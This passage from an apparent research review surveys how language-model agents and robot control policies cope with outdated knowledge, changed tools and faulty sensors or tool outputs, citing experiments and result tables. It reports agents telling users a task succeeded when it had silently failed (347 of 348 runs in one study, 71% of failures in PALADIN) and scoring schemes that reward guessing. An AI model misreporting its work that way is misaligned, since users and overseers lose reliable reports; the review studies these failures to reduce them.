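More capable models relied much less on the outdated conclusion, and the correct one saved them work. The smallest model gained about as much from the correct conclusion as it lost to the outdated copies. The paper calls the middling range of capability where inheritance does net harm a "danger band", but only the 1.7B model fell in it on these tasks at their normal difficulty. In a similar test of three Llama models, the smallest was also harmed, which suggests a minimum capability for resisting outdated conclusions rather than a band.

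The larger models' resistance to the outdated conclusion depended on having the correct one to compare it with. When the sub-agents received only the raw data and the outdated conclusion, the four models from 0.6B to 8B followed that conclusion in 69 to 97% of cases, even though they could have calculated the right answer from the data.

### Tools that change after an agent has learned them

An agent's knowledge of how to use a tool can also become outdated. *Experience Rot* (Xu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) tested this in 12,624 runs with six models, including DeepSeek-V4-Flash and MiniMax-M3. In one example, an agent schedules a meeting and lists the participants in a field called "attendees". The service then renames the field "guests". For the next meeting, the agent receives a tool definition with the new name but still writes "attendees". The service accepts the request but ignores the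 unknown field, so it stores a meeting with no participants. The agent then tells the user that it has scheduled the meeting.

The researchers compared agents that had already completed a similar task with agents that had not. Some changes altered a field or its allowed values, while others altered what a number meant, such as whether priority 1 was the highest or the lowest.

| Experience with the tool | Success, complete documentation | Success, incomplete documentation |
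|---|---|---|
| None | 88–100% | 63% |
| From the current version | 100% | 100% |
| From another version | 26–49% | 23% |

Experience helped agents while the tool stayed the same, but after the tool changed, experienced agents did worse than those without experience. With complete documentation, the agents reported success in 347 of the 348 runs that failed because of outdated experience. At most 6% of experienced agents searched the documentation, whether or not their experience was current. Agents without experience searched it in 70% of runs when a number's meaning had changed, and in all runs when only the documentation gave the field names. One model noticed that a field was missing from the tool's definition but reasoned, "The tool accepted duration_minutes before. I'll do the same."

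More practice before a change made agents less likely to succeed after it. Their success rate fell from 46% with one earlier task in the conversation to 26% with ten. The damage was smaller when agents kept their experience in notes or saved scripts, but it was still 20 to 30 percentage points. The models also differed, and Qwen3.8-Flash, which checked the stored result after every write, nearly always corrected its mistakes. The services were small and built to fail silently, so the results don't show how often agents encounter such changes in real use.

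Memory can also help an agent adapt to a change. *ScrambleToolBench* (2026) changes what tool commands do during a task and counts how often agents use a command that is no longer valid. Persistent memory cut these invalid uses from 3.67 to 2.05 per task for Qwen 3.6 27B, but raised them from 2.38 to 2.76 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Memory may help if the agent records the new command as soon as it finds it, but may do harm if the old entry stays.

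### Do agents know when to repeat a call?

*Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues, 2025) tested whether agents recheck information that may be out of date, such as a stock price from a few minutes ago, but not facts that stay the same, such as the radius of the Earth. The researchers wrote conversations in which a tool had already supplied the information needed for the user's last question, then varied how much time passed before that question. At least five people judged whether the agent should call the tool again, and the researchers kept the 3,016 cases with clear agreement.

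The score averages how often the agent made a new tool call when one was needed and how often it answered directly when one wasn't. An agent that always calls the tool, or never does, scores 50%. Without timestamps, the best of 18 models scored just over 55%. With a timestamp on every message, none scored above 65%. Most models called tools more often when they had timestamps, whether or not they needed to, so they became more cautious but not much better at telling the two cases apart. The Qwen3 models mentioned a timestamp in their written reasoning less than 4% of the time. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

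### Choosing a remedy

Timestamps work best when an agent has two conflicting values and needs to know which is newer. In the memory tests, adding accurate dates and sources raised the two larger models' accuracy on conflicting values from 37% to 90% and from 41% to 95%. The two smaller models reached only 79% and 72%. Removing the outdated value raised all four to at least 95%, but a system can do that only if it already knows which value is outdated. When the agent has only one value, a timestamp gives its age, but the agent must still judge whether the value is too old.

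An expiry rule makes that judgement in advance. Suppose a fact changes at random, once every *T* days on average. The probability that it has changed by age *t* is 1 − e^(−*t*/*T*). If a check costs *k* and acting on an outdated value costs *L*, where *L* is greater than *k*, checking is worthwhile once

*t* > −*T* × ln(1 − *k*/*L*)

Suppose a fact changes every 10 days on average. If a mistake is twice as bad as having to check, checking is justified after 6.9 days. If the mistake is 100 times as bad, the agent should check after 2.4 hours. A harness can easily enforce a single expiry time for each kind of fact, but that time will be too long for some actions and too short for others. A single expiry time also works badly for facts that change at irregular moments, such as a tool's field names.

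Before an action that can't be undone, *L* is large, so the agent should look again even if its information is recent. Xu and colleagues' experiments show that what it looks at also matters. The table gives the success rates of agents with outdated experience when they were given different kinds of help.

| Added to the prompt | Complete documentation | Incomplete documentation |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 46% | 23% |
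| Instruction to read the documentation, in the general instructions | 29% | not reported |
| Same instruction, next to the request | 99% | 25% |
| Instruction to check the stored result after writing | 91% | 69% |

Version numbers and a notice that the service had been updated raised success only to 50%. Reading the documentation solved the problem when it contained the answer and the reminder came with the request. Checking the stored result helped with both kinds of documentation, but it more than doubled the number of model calls. It also comes too late for actions like sending an email. Where a tool allows it, an agent can create a draft and read it back before sending it.

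The agents could also learn to check from an example. When the researchers replaced the earlier task with a hand-written one that included a check of the stored result, success after a change rose to 88%, compared with 58% when the example had no check. A saved procedure that includes its own check may therefore be safer to reuse when it is out of date than one that records only the successful call.

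An agent can also decide whether each new measurement is worth the resources it uses, as the radio monitor that Stamatakis and colleagues studied does with its probes. For language models, Cheng and colleagues found that a general reminder about elapsed time had almost no effect, and that detailed rules with examples mainly helped the strongest reasoning models. Training small open models on people's preferences greatly improved their performance on scenarios they had not seen. But those preferences don't include how much harm a wrong answer would do, so the training may not teach a model to check more carefully when a mistake would be more harmful.

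Agents are less likely to check an outdated memory when they can take fewer verification actions. Kazuki Nakayashiki's *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* (2026), as Xu and colleagues summarise it, gave agents inherited memories that contained an outdated constraint. When the agents could use four of six possible verification actions, they checked the source record in 88.7% of cases. When they could use only two, they rarely checked it.

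## Which architectures and training methods make control policies robust to sensor failure?

Designers can make a policy more robust to sensor failure by making sensors fail during training, giving the policy memory to fill in missing readings, comparing each observation with a prediction, or adding spare sensors. How well each method works depends heavily on whether the policy receives a signal identifying the bad reading.

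### Training with simulated failures

Rodrigues and Azevedo (2019), in *Towards Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Signal Control*, trained a controller to choose which lanes get a green light at a simulated junction. Road sensors tend to fail in bursts, so each working sensor in the simulation had a 1% chance of failing at each step, and each failed one had a 5% chance of recovering. These rates imply that a failure lasts 20 steps on average (1 / 0.05) and that each sensor is down about 17% of the time (0.01 / (0.01 + 0.05)). A failed sensor reported a queue of zero, the same reading as an empty lane.

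The controller trained with these failures, and its inputs also reduced their effect. For each group of lanes that share a green light, it received only the length of the longest queue, so a false zero in one lane had no effect if another lane's queue was longer. It also received the time since each group last had a green light, which no sensor fault could alter.

Rodrigues and Azevedo then added dropout, which randomly switches off network units during training so that the output can't depend on just a few of them. The table shows average travel times in seconds. With working sensors, the learned controller averaged 202 seconds and a conventional traffic-responsive one averaged 300.

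| Failure | Without dropout | With dropout |
|---|---|---|
| Bursts in single lanes | 315 | 222 |
| Bursts in whole groups of lanes | 355 | 286 |
| Bursts ten times as long, single lanes | 259 | 233 |
| Bursts ten times as long, whole groups | 437 | 281 |
| One lane out for two hours | 223 | 215 |
| One group out for two hours | 241 | 234 |

Dropout helped in every case. The paper concludes that the learned controller with faulty sensors significantly outperforms conventional controllers with working ones. The advantage is clear when single lanes fail but small when whole groups fail. The 281-second result has a standard deviation of 31 seconds across ten runs, so some of those runs were probably slower than the conventional controller.

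Random failures give the policy equal practice at losing every sensor, even if it depends on one far more than the others. Stahlhofen, Hermes and colleagues (2026), in *ADMISSABLE*, direct the practice to where the policy is weakest. Their training loop works as follows:

1. At the start of each episode, the program picks one input to hide until the episode ends. At first, every input is equally likely.
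2. It replaces the hidden input with zero and gives the policy an extra list of flags showing which input is missing. The policy then trains as usual.
3. Every 5,000 steps, the program tests the policy with each input hidden in turn and records the average return, which is the total reward in an episode.
4. It makes each input's chance of being hidden proportional to 1 / return.

Suppose a policy has three inputs and its return is 1,000 without the first, 500 without the second and 100 without the third. The program then hides the first in about 8% of episodes, the second in about 15% and the third in about 77%. It keeps some randomness because always hiding the input whose loss lowers the return most could make training unstable and cause the policy to lose its ability to work without the others.

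The team trained three simulated walking robots and scored each policy by its return with its most important input hidden. The method beat uniformly random hiding on all three, and its advantage grew with the number of inputs (11 on Hopper, 17 on Walker and 105 on Ant). On Ant, the policy trained with random hiding still failed badly when it lost its most important input. Random hiding removes any particular one of the 105 inputs in fewer than 1% of episodes, which helps explain the failure. A test that averaged over all the inputs could easily miss such a weakness.

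Stahlhofen and colleagues hid only one input at a time. Extending the loop to two at a time would mean testing 5,460 pairs on Ant at every update. The policy also depends on flags that mark which sensors are working. If a sensor silently sends zero, its flag still marks it as working, a combination that never occurred in training.

Training with sensor failures also matters when a robot gains a sensor. *Beyond Egocentric Limits* (2025) tested a four-legged robot with a second camera mounted away from its body. In one illustrated trial, a policy trained without disconnections relied too much on this camera and failed on a step down when the camera's signal dropped, while a policy trained with random disconnections adapted.

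### Filling gaps from memory

A policy with a memory can estimate a missing reading from earlier ones. In Wang, He and Tan (2019), *Robust Reinforcement Learning in POMDPs with Incomplete and Noisy Observations*, a method called BI-PPO maintains a best estimate of the world's state and a measure of its uncertainty. At each step, a learned model predicts the new state from the last estimate and action. The method then corrects the prediction using the readings that arrived:

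new estimate = prediction + *F* × (reading − prediction)

For a single sensor, the gain *F* is the prediction's variance divided by the sum of that variance and the sensor's noise variance. Suppose the model predicts that a cart is at 10 cm, with a variance of 4, and a sensor with a noise variance of 1 reads 13 cm. The gain is 4 / (4 + 1) = 0.8, so the new estimate is 12.4 cm.

The position reading can also help replace a missing speed reading, because a cart that is further along than predicted is probably moving faster. If the errors in predicted position and speed have a covariance of 2, the gain for speed is 2 / 5 = 0.4. The 3 cm difference between the measured and predicted positions then raises the speed estimate by 1.2 cm per step.

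Wang, He and Tan tested BI-PPO on eight simulated control tasks with up to 30% of readings missing. It generally did much better than filling each gap with the last known value. It also beat recurrent networks, which have a built-in memory, even though the recurrent networks trained for ten times as many steps. No method balanced a double pendulum well at high rates of missing readings, perhaps because that task needs every input.

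These tests provide little evidence about permanent sensor failure. The simulator removed readings at random, independently at each step, so even at a 30% missing rate, the chance of a sensor being missing for ten given steps in a row was only about six in a million.

BI-PPO also works only if missing readings are identified as missing. If the cart's sensor falsely reads 40 cm, the same gain of 0.8 moves the estimate from 10 cm to 34 cm. The paper leaves sudden wrong values to future work and suggests treating them as outliers. The method also assumes that whether a reading goes missing doesn't depend on the hidden state. A camera that fails because the robot has fallen on it would break this assumption.

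### A gate that learns how far to rely on vision

Miki, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Learning robust perceptive locomotion for quadrupedal robots in the wild*, built a controller that needs no missing-data flag. Their four-legged robot, ANYmal, uses LiDAR or depth cameras to map the height of the ground around its feet. A recurrent network combines this map with proprioception and its own memory into a provisional belief *b*′. A gate then controls how much of the map enters the final belief *b*:

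*α* = *σ*(*g*(*b*′))

*b* = *h*(*b*′) + *α* × *e*

Here *e* is the encoded map, *g* and *h* are learned networks, and *σ* keeps each value of *α* between 0 and 1. When *α* is near 0, the gate blocks most of the map information and the robot relies on proprioception to walk.

The gate was trained by imitation. The team first trained a teacher policy in simulation with perfect knowledge of the terrain, then trained a student policy to copy the teacher's actions and reconstruct the true terrain from a noisy map. The map had ordinary noise in 60% of episodes, large offsets in 30%, and noise strong enough to make it useless in the other 10%. To match the teacher in all three conditions, the student had to learn to recognize when its other sensors contradicted the map.

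Miki and colleagues tested the trained policy by covering the robot's sensors, which filled the map with random heights. The robot bumped into the first stair, adjusted its gait and climbed. On the way down it landed hard on its front feet but kept its balance. They also gave it a foam block that looked solid. The robot stepped on the block as if it would hold, then corrected its estimate of the ground's height when the foam gave way.

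The controller can therefore handle a plausible wrong value, but only after a foot has tested it, which is too late at a cliff. Where an edge blocks the sensors' view, the policy acts as if the ground continues, and the paper warns that the robot might step off and fall. The gate also covers only the terrain map, so it does not protect against joint sensor or gyroscope faults, such as the gyroscope offset that stopped the robot in Ziegler and colleagues' tests from walking properly.

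The robot gained this robustness while keeping the benefits of vision. It walked at 1.2 m/s, compared with 0.6 m/s for an earlier controller without vision. It reliably climbed steps up to 30.5 cm high, while the earlier controller began to struggle at 20 cm. It also completed a 2.2 km mountain hike without falling.

### Blocking a bad image or repairing it

Newer robots use depth images directly instead of a map. In *PROOF*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a policy for the four-legged Go2 that either uses the camera's information in full or blocks it completely, depending on a learned score. The policy blocks the information when the score falls below 0.5 and uses it again only when the score reaches 0.8, which prevents rapid switching.

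The team tested three versions in simulation with severely corrupted depth images.

| Terrain | No practice without vision | Practice, but no gate | Practice and gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rough ground | 0% | 96% | 100% |
| Uphill | 0% | 79% | 99% |
| Downhill | 0% | 84% | 100% |
| Stairs up | 0% | 73% | 95% |
| Stairs down | 0% | 91% | 100% |

Most of the robustness came from the teacher's practice at walking without terrain information, which the student then copied. The gate and the uncertainty estimate that feeds it added 4 to 22 percentage points. The gate learned from images labelled as clean or corrupted, but it also rejected stripes and reflections absent from its training. Those tests cover only a few of the ways a camera can fail. *REDACT* (2026) points out that a learned selector must retain useful visual information under degradations its training did not include.

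Blocking a partly damaged image also discards the parts that are still usable. *CAP* (2026) instead trains a world model for a humanoid robot to reconstruct a clean depth image from a corrupted one. The policy always receives both this reconstruction and a summary of recent proprioception. During training, the world model's output is sometimes deleted, made noisy or replaced with another robot's output, so the policy also learns to walk without reliable vision.

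The table gives average success over stairs, platforms, gaps and hurdles in simulation. PIE is an earlier method that also reconstructs terrain.

| Method | Clean images | Corrupted images |
|---|---|---|
| CAP | 99.6% | 97.9% |
| CAP without corrupted images in training | 99.6% | 89.2% |
| PIE | 97.9% | 88.4% |
| Switching to walking without vision | 93.6% | 20.1% |

Training on corrupted images improved robustness by almost 9 points without reducing performance on clean images. The switching method still climbed stairs 81% of the time but never crossed the other obstacles, which a robot has to see in advance. However, the switching method had been trained with only ordinary sensor noise, so the comparison exaggerates the benefit of repairing images over blocking them.

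CAP can bridge a short interruption because its world model predicts what comes next. If the images stay uninformative, the prediction can drift from the real ground, especially on unfamiliar terrain, so CAP also needs the proprioceptive summary.

### Rejecting observations that surprise a world model

An agent can also use a world model to judge whether an observation is credible. Zollicoffer and colleagues measure surprise by how much a new observation changes the model's predicted state. They calculate this as the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the prediction to the updated estimate, which is zero if the observation changes nothing.

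When an agent has several sensors, the method first computes the surprise from each sensor alone. It then removes sensors one by one, starting with the most surprising, and uses whichever combination gives the least surprise. For seven sensors, this takes about 14 evaluations, compared with 128 for testing every subset. The world model has to train with randomly missing sensors, because otherwise removing a sensor would itself increase the surprise.

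The team tested this in CARLA, a driving simulator, with up to five faulty sensors and at least one working sensor at all times. The agent was not told which sensors had failed. As faults accumulated, the standard agent's scores often fell to near or below zero, while this agent's fell only mildly. On one task, it did about as well under random pixel noise as an agent that had trained on such noise.

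An agent with only one camera can't switch to another sensor, so it uses its world model's predictions when an image is unreliable. The world model tries to reconstruct each image, and the agent rejects the image if the reconstruction error is too large. The agent then acts on the predicted state until an acceptable image arrives, and uses that image to realign its memory. It may use a cleaned-up version of any image it accepts.

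Zollicoffer and colleagues set the rejection threshold at five standard deviations above the average error in normal driving. If the errors followed a normal distribution, a healthy image would exceed this threshold about once in 3.5 million frames. Real errors may have a longer tail, and without any assumption about their distribution, the only guarantee is that at most 1 in 26 healthy images would exceed it.

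In a four-lane driving task, this method scored highest under all five kinds of image corruption. The share of corrupted frames generally mattered more than how badly each was corrupted, as one would expect if predictions drift during long gaps.

To decide which images to reject, the team also tried the surprise measure from the multi-sensor method and a classifier trained to recognise random pixel noise. The table gives driving scores with 75% of frames corrupted.

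| Corruption | Trained classifier | Surprise |
|---|---|---|
| Random pixel noise | 572 | 242 |
| Blocked regions | 484 | 276 |
| Colour fringes | −188 | 106 |
| Unstable brightness | −466 | 72 |
| Glare | −578 | 100 |

The scores vary widely between runs, but overall the classifier did better than surprise on the noise it had trained on and on blocked regions, and failed badly on the other three. Surprise was less effective at its best but never failed as badly, which is valuable when a designer doesn't know what fault to expect.

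In the multi-sensor tests, scores declined almost steadily as images were delayed longer. The single-camera method may be even more vulnerable to delays, though its tests did not include them. It calculates the reconstruction error with the model's memory reset, so the error measures whether an image resembles normal images, not whether it follows from the previous one. A frozen picture of an ordinary road would probably pass as normal.

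### When the surprise is real

A surprising observation may be accurate. The world model learned what usually happens, so a child running into the road could produce a large prediction error, as a damaged camera would. Suppose one frame in 10,000 is corrupted, one in 1,000 shows a real event absent from the model's training data, and both always exceed the rejection threshold. Then only one in 11 rejected frames is corrupted. For the other ten, the agent discards a correct frame and acts on a prediction that omits the event.

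PROOF shows that measured uncertainty can rise without a sensor fault. When the Go2 jumped over a gap, its uncertainty about the terrain rose sharply in mid-air because the edge of the gap had left the camera's view, although the camera was working normally. The gate stayed open on clean images during such manoeuvres, perhaps because it had been trained separately on labelled faults. An alarm based on uncertainty alone could have cut off vision during the jump.

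Zollicoffer and colleagues gave agents six views of the same scene in Crafter, a survival game, and changed the game's world. In one test they turned all the grass yellow, and in another they made some cows attack like zombies. The agents scored higher when they ignored the most surprising views. Ignoring yellow grass is sensible because its colour doesn't affect the game. But an attacking cow is dangerous, and an agent that discards the views showing it may miss the chance to respond.

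Using several sensors can help distinguish a real obstacle from a camera fault, because an obstacle should produce surprising readings from both a camera and a LiDAR, while a camera fault should produce them only from the camera. However, a rule that only minimises surprise doesn't use this agreement. If a third input, such as a route map, doesn't show the obstacle, the rule could discard the two sensors that do.

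### Spare sensors and flexible networks

If a sensor fails with probability *d*, an independent backup reduces the chance of losing its reading to *d*², so a 10% risk becomes 1%. In *Optimizing Sensor Redundancy in Sequential Decision-Making Problems* (2024), Nüßlein, Zorn and colleagues used this to choose which sensors to back up when the budget won't cover them all. They measured how a trained policy performed with each sensor, and each pair of sensors, set to zero for a whole episode. They then searched for the set of backups within budget that should raise the average return the most.

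| Task | No backups | Chosen backups | All backups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 424 | 493 | 499 |
| Hopper | 1,979 | 2,674 | 3,221 |
| Grasping with a robot arm | 22.3 | 29.4 | 30.4 |

On the robot arm, the chosen backups provided 88% of the benefit of backing up everything, compared with 56% on Hopper. But the calculation assumes that sensors fail independently. If one failure in ten has a cause that disables both sensors, a backup reduces the 10% risk to about 1.8% rather than 1%. The calculation also assumes that the system switches to the backup when the main sensor fails. If the main sensor sends a plausible wrong value instead, the disagreement between the two sensors doesn't show which one to use.

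A network can also be designed to accept whatever inputs are available. In Tang and Ha (2021), *The Sensory Neuron as a Transformer*, every input goes through an identical small network, which also receives the agent's last action. This network produces a key, which helps to identify the kind of reading, and a value, which carries its content. The next layer combines them:

*m* = *σ*(*QK*ᵀ / √*d*)*V*

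*K* and *V* contain the keys and values, *Q* is a fixed set of queries that determines how much weight each input gets, *d* is the length of a query, and *σ* is a nonlinear function. (The formula omits learned scaling matrices.) The result is a sum of contributions from all the inputs, so their order doesn't matter and a missing input only removes one term.

Tang and Ha tested the design on swinging up and balancing a pole, with 1,000 episodes per condition. The ordinary network in the last column trained with ten inputs because it can only take a fixed number.

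| Network | Five inputs | Shuffled | Five noise inputs added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 593 | 38 | 137 |
| Tang and Ha's | 472 | 471 | 461 |

The flexible network scored 20% lower on normal inputs because it needs time in each episode to identify its inputs. When the researchers reshuffled the inputs every 25 steps, its score fell to 107. The noise test is easier than a real sensor failure, since all five useful inputs kept working. It shows that the network can ignore useless channels, but not that it can work when a channel it needs starts sending wrong values.

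A network that can accept missing inputs may still perform poorly without them. *Masked Sensory-Temporal Attention for Sensor Generalization in Quadruped Locomotion* (2024) describes a similar network for four-legged robots. When trained with no inputs hidden, it worked very well with complete data but poorly when some inputs were missing.

### What the methods require and cost

The last column compares each method with a similar policy that lacks it, where the papers allow this.

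| Method | Needs a missing-data flag | Plausible wrong values | Effect when sensors work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic controller with dropout | No | Handles false zeros like those in training | Little change from dropout |
| ADMISSABLE | Yes | Not tested | Not reported |
| BI-PPO | Yes | Pull the estimate off course | Higher scores on five of eight tasks, lower on two |
| Miki and colleagues' gate | No | Corrected after contact | Much faster than walking without vision |
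| PROOF | Only in training | Tested on obvious image damage | Not measured separately |
| CAP | No | Tested on damaged depth images | No loss from noise training |
| Surprise | No | Rejected if they look abnormal | Similar final scores after training with missing sensors |
| Backup sensors | Yes, to switch over | Not handled | Extra hardware |
| Tang and Ha's network | Yes, to omit an input | Ignores extra noise channels | 20% lower on the pole task |

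Ordinary code can flag a sensor that stops sending data, but a silent fault triggers no such flag. The two controllers that coped with plausible but wrong sensor values had other evidence that could reveal the errors. The traffic controller had data on how long each group of lanes had waited, and the ANYmal robot could detect the ground through contact.

These methods usually reduce performance on clean inputs only slightly, if at all. In *Learning End-to-end Multimodal Sensor Policies for Autonomous Navigation* (2017), randomly removing sensors during training slightly lowered final performance. BI-PPO's gains probably come from learning to predict the world alongside the policy, which can improve the policy even when nothing is missing. But BI-PPO needs more computation. An episode took 5.1 seconds to run, compared with 2.7 for simpler ways of filling gaps, and the time grows with the cube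 of the number of available readings. That could be too slow for a robot that has to choose an action 50 times a second.

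## Can prompts and training teach language-model agents to handle faulty tools?

A walking robot loses reward when a broken sensor makes it fall, so training with faults teaches it to avoid falling. Language models often get no such signal. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that the usual way of scoring answers rewards guessing, because a wrong answer scores no lower than "I don't know".

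Suppose a user asks which of four warehouses holds a spare part, and the stock database times out. If a correct answer scores 1 point and anything else scores 0, an agent that picks a warehouse at random scores 0.25 points on average, while one that admits ignorance scores 0. Under this scoring, guessing is the better strategy whenever it has some chance of being right. Kalai and colleagues checked ten popular benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know". Their argument also applies to agents that can search, since guessing still raises the expected score when a search finds nothing useful. The survey covers public benchmarks, not developers' private training rewards, so it shows what developers have a reason to optimise for but not how they trained any particular model.

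Their remedy is to subtract points for wrong answers and state the penalty in the question. If the model should answer only when it is more than *t* confident, a wrong answer costs *t* / (1 − *t*) points. A model with confidence *p* then expects to earn

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t* / (1 − *t*)

which is above zero only if *p* is greater than *t*. With *t* = 0.9, the penalty is 9 points and the random guess about the warehouse earns 0.25 − 0.75 × 9 = −6.5 on average, so the agent should say that it doesn't know.

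The penalty helps much less with silent faults. If the database returns the wrong warehouse without an error, the agent may be 97% confident in that result. At that confidence, answering has an expected score of 0.97 − 0.03 × 9 = 0.70, so the agent should still answer. To avoid this mistake, it also has to learn when to be less confident in a tool.

### Instructions and labels

The simplest intervention is to tell the agent what to do about a suspicious result. A warning helped a lot with Sun and colleagues' broken calculator and in ToolMaze, while Kraishan's instruction to check each result had no measurable effect. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang and colleagues tested three more specific instructions on six models:

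- *Compare* told the agent to compare the central claim in a result with what it already knew and with the requirements of the task.
- *Verify* told it to make a different follow-up call if a result conflicted with its knowledge or the task.
- *Disclose* told it to report any conflict to the user and explain which claim it used.

Without these instructions, the models adopted 75% of the plausible errors from search, 39% from the sub-agent and 40% from the code tool. The table shows how each instruction changed adoption and, after the slash, accuracy when the tool worked. All changes are in percentage points and compare results on the same questions or documents.

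| Instruction | Search | Sub-agent | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare | −5.3 / −3.3 | −9.8 / −4.5 | −9.0 / +0.2 |
| Verify | −4.0 / −0.1 | −4.0 / +1.8 | −9.8 / +0.1 |
| Disclose | −2.9 / −0.9 | −1.0 / −1.8 | −1.6 / +0.1 |

*Verify* offers the best balance, since it reduced adoption with all three tools and barely reduced accuracy. But it didn't stop most of the errors that got through before. The instruction applies only once the agent has noticed a conflict, and in the code task every follow-up run was corrupted by the same factor. It might help more where the agent has a second, working source.

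Comparing a result with prior knowledge helps only if the agent has relevant knowledge. *Compare* reduced adoption of false search results from 73% to 60% for facts that never change, but only from 80% to 76% for facts that change quickly. On summaries of nineteenth-century novels, adoption fell from 33% to 11%, but accuracy with correct summaries also fell, from 60% to 50%, because the models had become more sceptical of those too.

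Almost all of the loss of accuracy in search came from Qwen3-30B, whose accuracy with correct search results fell from 91% to 72% under *Compare*. The other five models changed by less than one point. When the search tool was corrupted, Qwen encountered the false answer in 49% of runs, down from 90%. It had probably begun to answer from memory instead of searching, so it missed correct results as well as corrupted ones.

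Effects on the other models varied just as widely. In the code task, *Verify* cut GPT-5.4-nano's adoption rate by 29 points but left Gemma-4-31B's unchanged. *Disclose* raised Muse-Glimmer-30B's adoption of false summaries by 11.5 points. A developer would therefore need to test an instruction on the model that will use it.

Yang and colleagues also attached labels to false search results. When they told the models to consider the labels, a "low" reliability label reduced adoption by 4 points, while a "high" label made no clear difference. Naming the source as X, the social network, reduced adoption by 3 points, but the effects of naming Wikipedia, Reuters or Reddit were too small to distinguish from chance. Without that instruction, none of the labels had a clear effect.

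Even with the "low" label, the models adopted about 70% of the false answers. The researchers could apply that label because they had planted the errors. A search provider would have to suspect a result before labeling it, and with a silent fault it usually has no reason to. The experiment also labeled only false results, so it doesn't show how often a mistaken "low" label would lead a model to reject a true one.

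### Training agents to resist false results

Training a model might work better than changing its instructions. Yang and colleagues tried three common training methods on three open models, using questions with synthetic search results.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model on examples of good behaviour, which makes similar responses more likely. One version used 194 successful runs in which the search results were correct. A second added 64 runs in which Qwen3-30B had answered correctly despite a false result.

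Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on pairs of responses to the same input, making the preferred response more likely relative to the other. In each of the 327 pairs here, the preferred response resisted a false search result and the other adopted it.

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) has the model write several answers to the same prompt, scores them, and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The team used each of 452 questions twice, once with correct search results and once with corrupted ones. The model wrote four answers each time, and each answer scored 1 if it was correct and 0 otherwise.

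In the table, the number before the slash is the change in how often the models adopted false search results, and the number after it is the change in their accuracy with correct results, both in percentage points. Before training, the models adopted 67 to 83% of the false results.

| Training | Qwen3-30B | GPT-OSS-20B | Gemma-4-31B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, correct results only | −1.2 / −1.2 | +12.1 / −11.0 | −6.1 / −7.2 |
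| SFT with examples of resistance | −4.5 / −2.2 | +9.7 / −8.9 | +4.4 / −3.6 |
| DPO | −4.8 / −1.7 | −1.4 / −0.7 | −1.1 / −0.2 |
| GRPO | −2.5 / −0.7 | +2.4 / +0.2 | +0.8 / 0.0 |

No method clearly reduced adoption in all three models while preserving accuracy. DPO came closest, but its effect was distinguishable from chance only for Qwen. SFT made GPT-OSS-20B worse on both measures. Qwen had generated all the SFT examples, and training GPT-OSS-20B to imitate them may have disrupted what it already did well.

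GRPO's reward has the flaw that Kalai and colleagues describe. If the model reports that the search results are unreliable, it scores 0, the same as if it had repeated the false result. If one of the model's four answers is correct, that answer scores 0.75 above the group's average and training reinforces it. But if all four are wrong, they all score the average, and the model has nothing to learn from. This would happen often when the search results are false and the model doesn't know the answer, which is when it most needs to learn to report a problem.

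These experiments were small, with a few hundred examples or questions, so they don't show that the methods can't work. In a further test, Gemma-4-12B was trained by distillation, in which a model learns to match a teacher model's probabilities for each word, on mixtures with 10 to 80% corrupted results. Its accuracy when the results were correct fell from 93% to between 59 and 73%, and it adopted false results slightly more often.

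The team also tried activation steering, which changes a model's internal activations as it generates text, without retraining it. They calculated the average difference between activations after corrupted and correct code outputs, then added a multiple of that difference to the model's activations as it solved 100 new arithmetic problems. A small multiple reduced how often Qwen3-30B adopted false outputs from 58% to 45% and raised its accuracy on those problems from 23% to 29%, without reducing accuracy when the tool worked. A multiple four times as large reduced adoption to 3%, but it also lowered accuracy with a working tool from 100% to 10%.

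Steering was less useful in the other two models. The small amount of steering reduced Gemma-4-31B's adoption of false outputs by 3 points but cut its accuracy with the corrupted tool from 17% to 7%. GPT-OSS-20B adopted fewer false outputs partly because it finished fewer problems. An agent's adoption rate can therefore fall without the agent finding the right answer more often.

### Training on visible errors

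Much larger gains have come from training agents to recover from errors they can see. In *PALADIN*, Vuddanti, Chittiprolu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on more than 50,000 examples of tool use, 80% of which contained a fault. They made the faulty examples by cutting off runs at the first error and having GPT-5 write a continuation in which the agent retries, changes the request, switches tools, or stops and explains the problem. The training gave extra weight to these recovery steps.

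When the agent meets an error, PALADIN also finds the most similar case in a bank of about 55 and supplies the matching recovery action. With both parts, Gemma-3-12B's recovery rate rose from 23.75% to 89.68% (the abstract gives 89.86%). The share of failures in which it falsely claimed success fell from 71% to about 17%.

The training accounts for only part of this gain. Without the bank of cases, the recovery rate was 61.4%. A comparison system without PALADIN's training reached 76.3% by having a separate critic model choose from prepared recovery actions. A good list of recovery actions therefore helped at least as much as training did. GPT-5 simulated the tools, wrote the training examples and graded the results against expected recovery strategies, so the scores may partly reflect how closely the agents copied GPT-5's approach.

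The evidence that the method works on errors absent from the bank is weak. Vuddanti and colleagues report that it does, but their recovery rates for those errors match the main results to the nearest tenth of a point for all four models. A separate test would be very unlikely to produce such a close match.

Most of the faults the paper lists are easy to detect, such as timeouts, rejected passwords, missing pages, server errors and unreadable data. It mentions partial results and silent failures among the faults that could be injected, but does not score them separately. The bank of cases would probably help little when a tool returns a plausible wrong number, because the system looks up a remedy only after it detects an error, and it finds the closest case by comparing error messages or similar signs.

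Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Tool Use via Fission-GRPO*, address the problem that GRPO learns nothing when every attempt fails. Their method adds a second round of practice:

1. The model makes eight attempts at a tool call, and training proceeds as in ordinary GRPO.
2. The program picks out the failed attempts and adds an error message to each. For a badly formatted call, the message comes from fixed rules. For other mistakes, another model compares the call with the correct one and writes a realistic error message that doesn't reveal the answer.
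3. The model makes several new attempts from that point, with its mistake and the message in view.
4. GRPO then reinforces the better recoveries.

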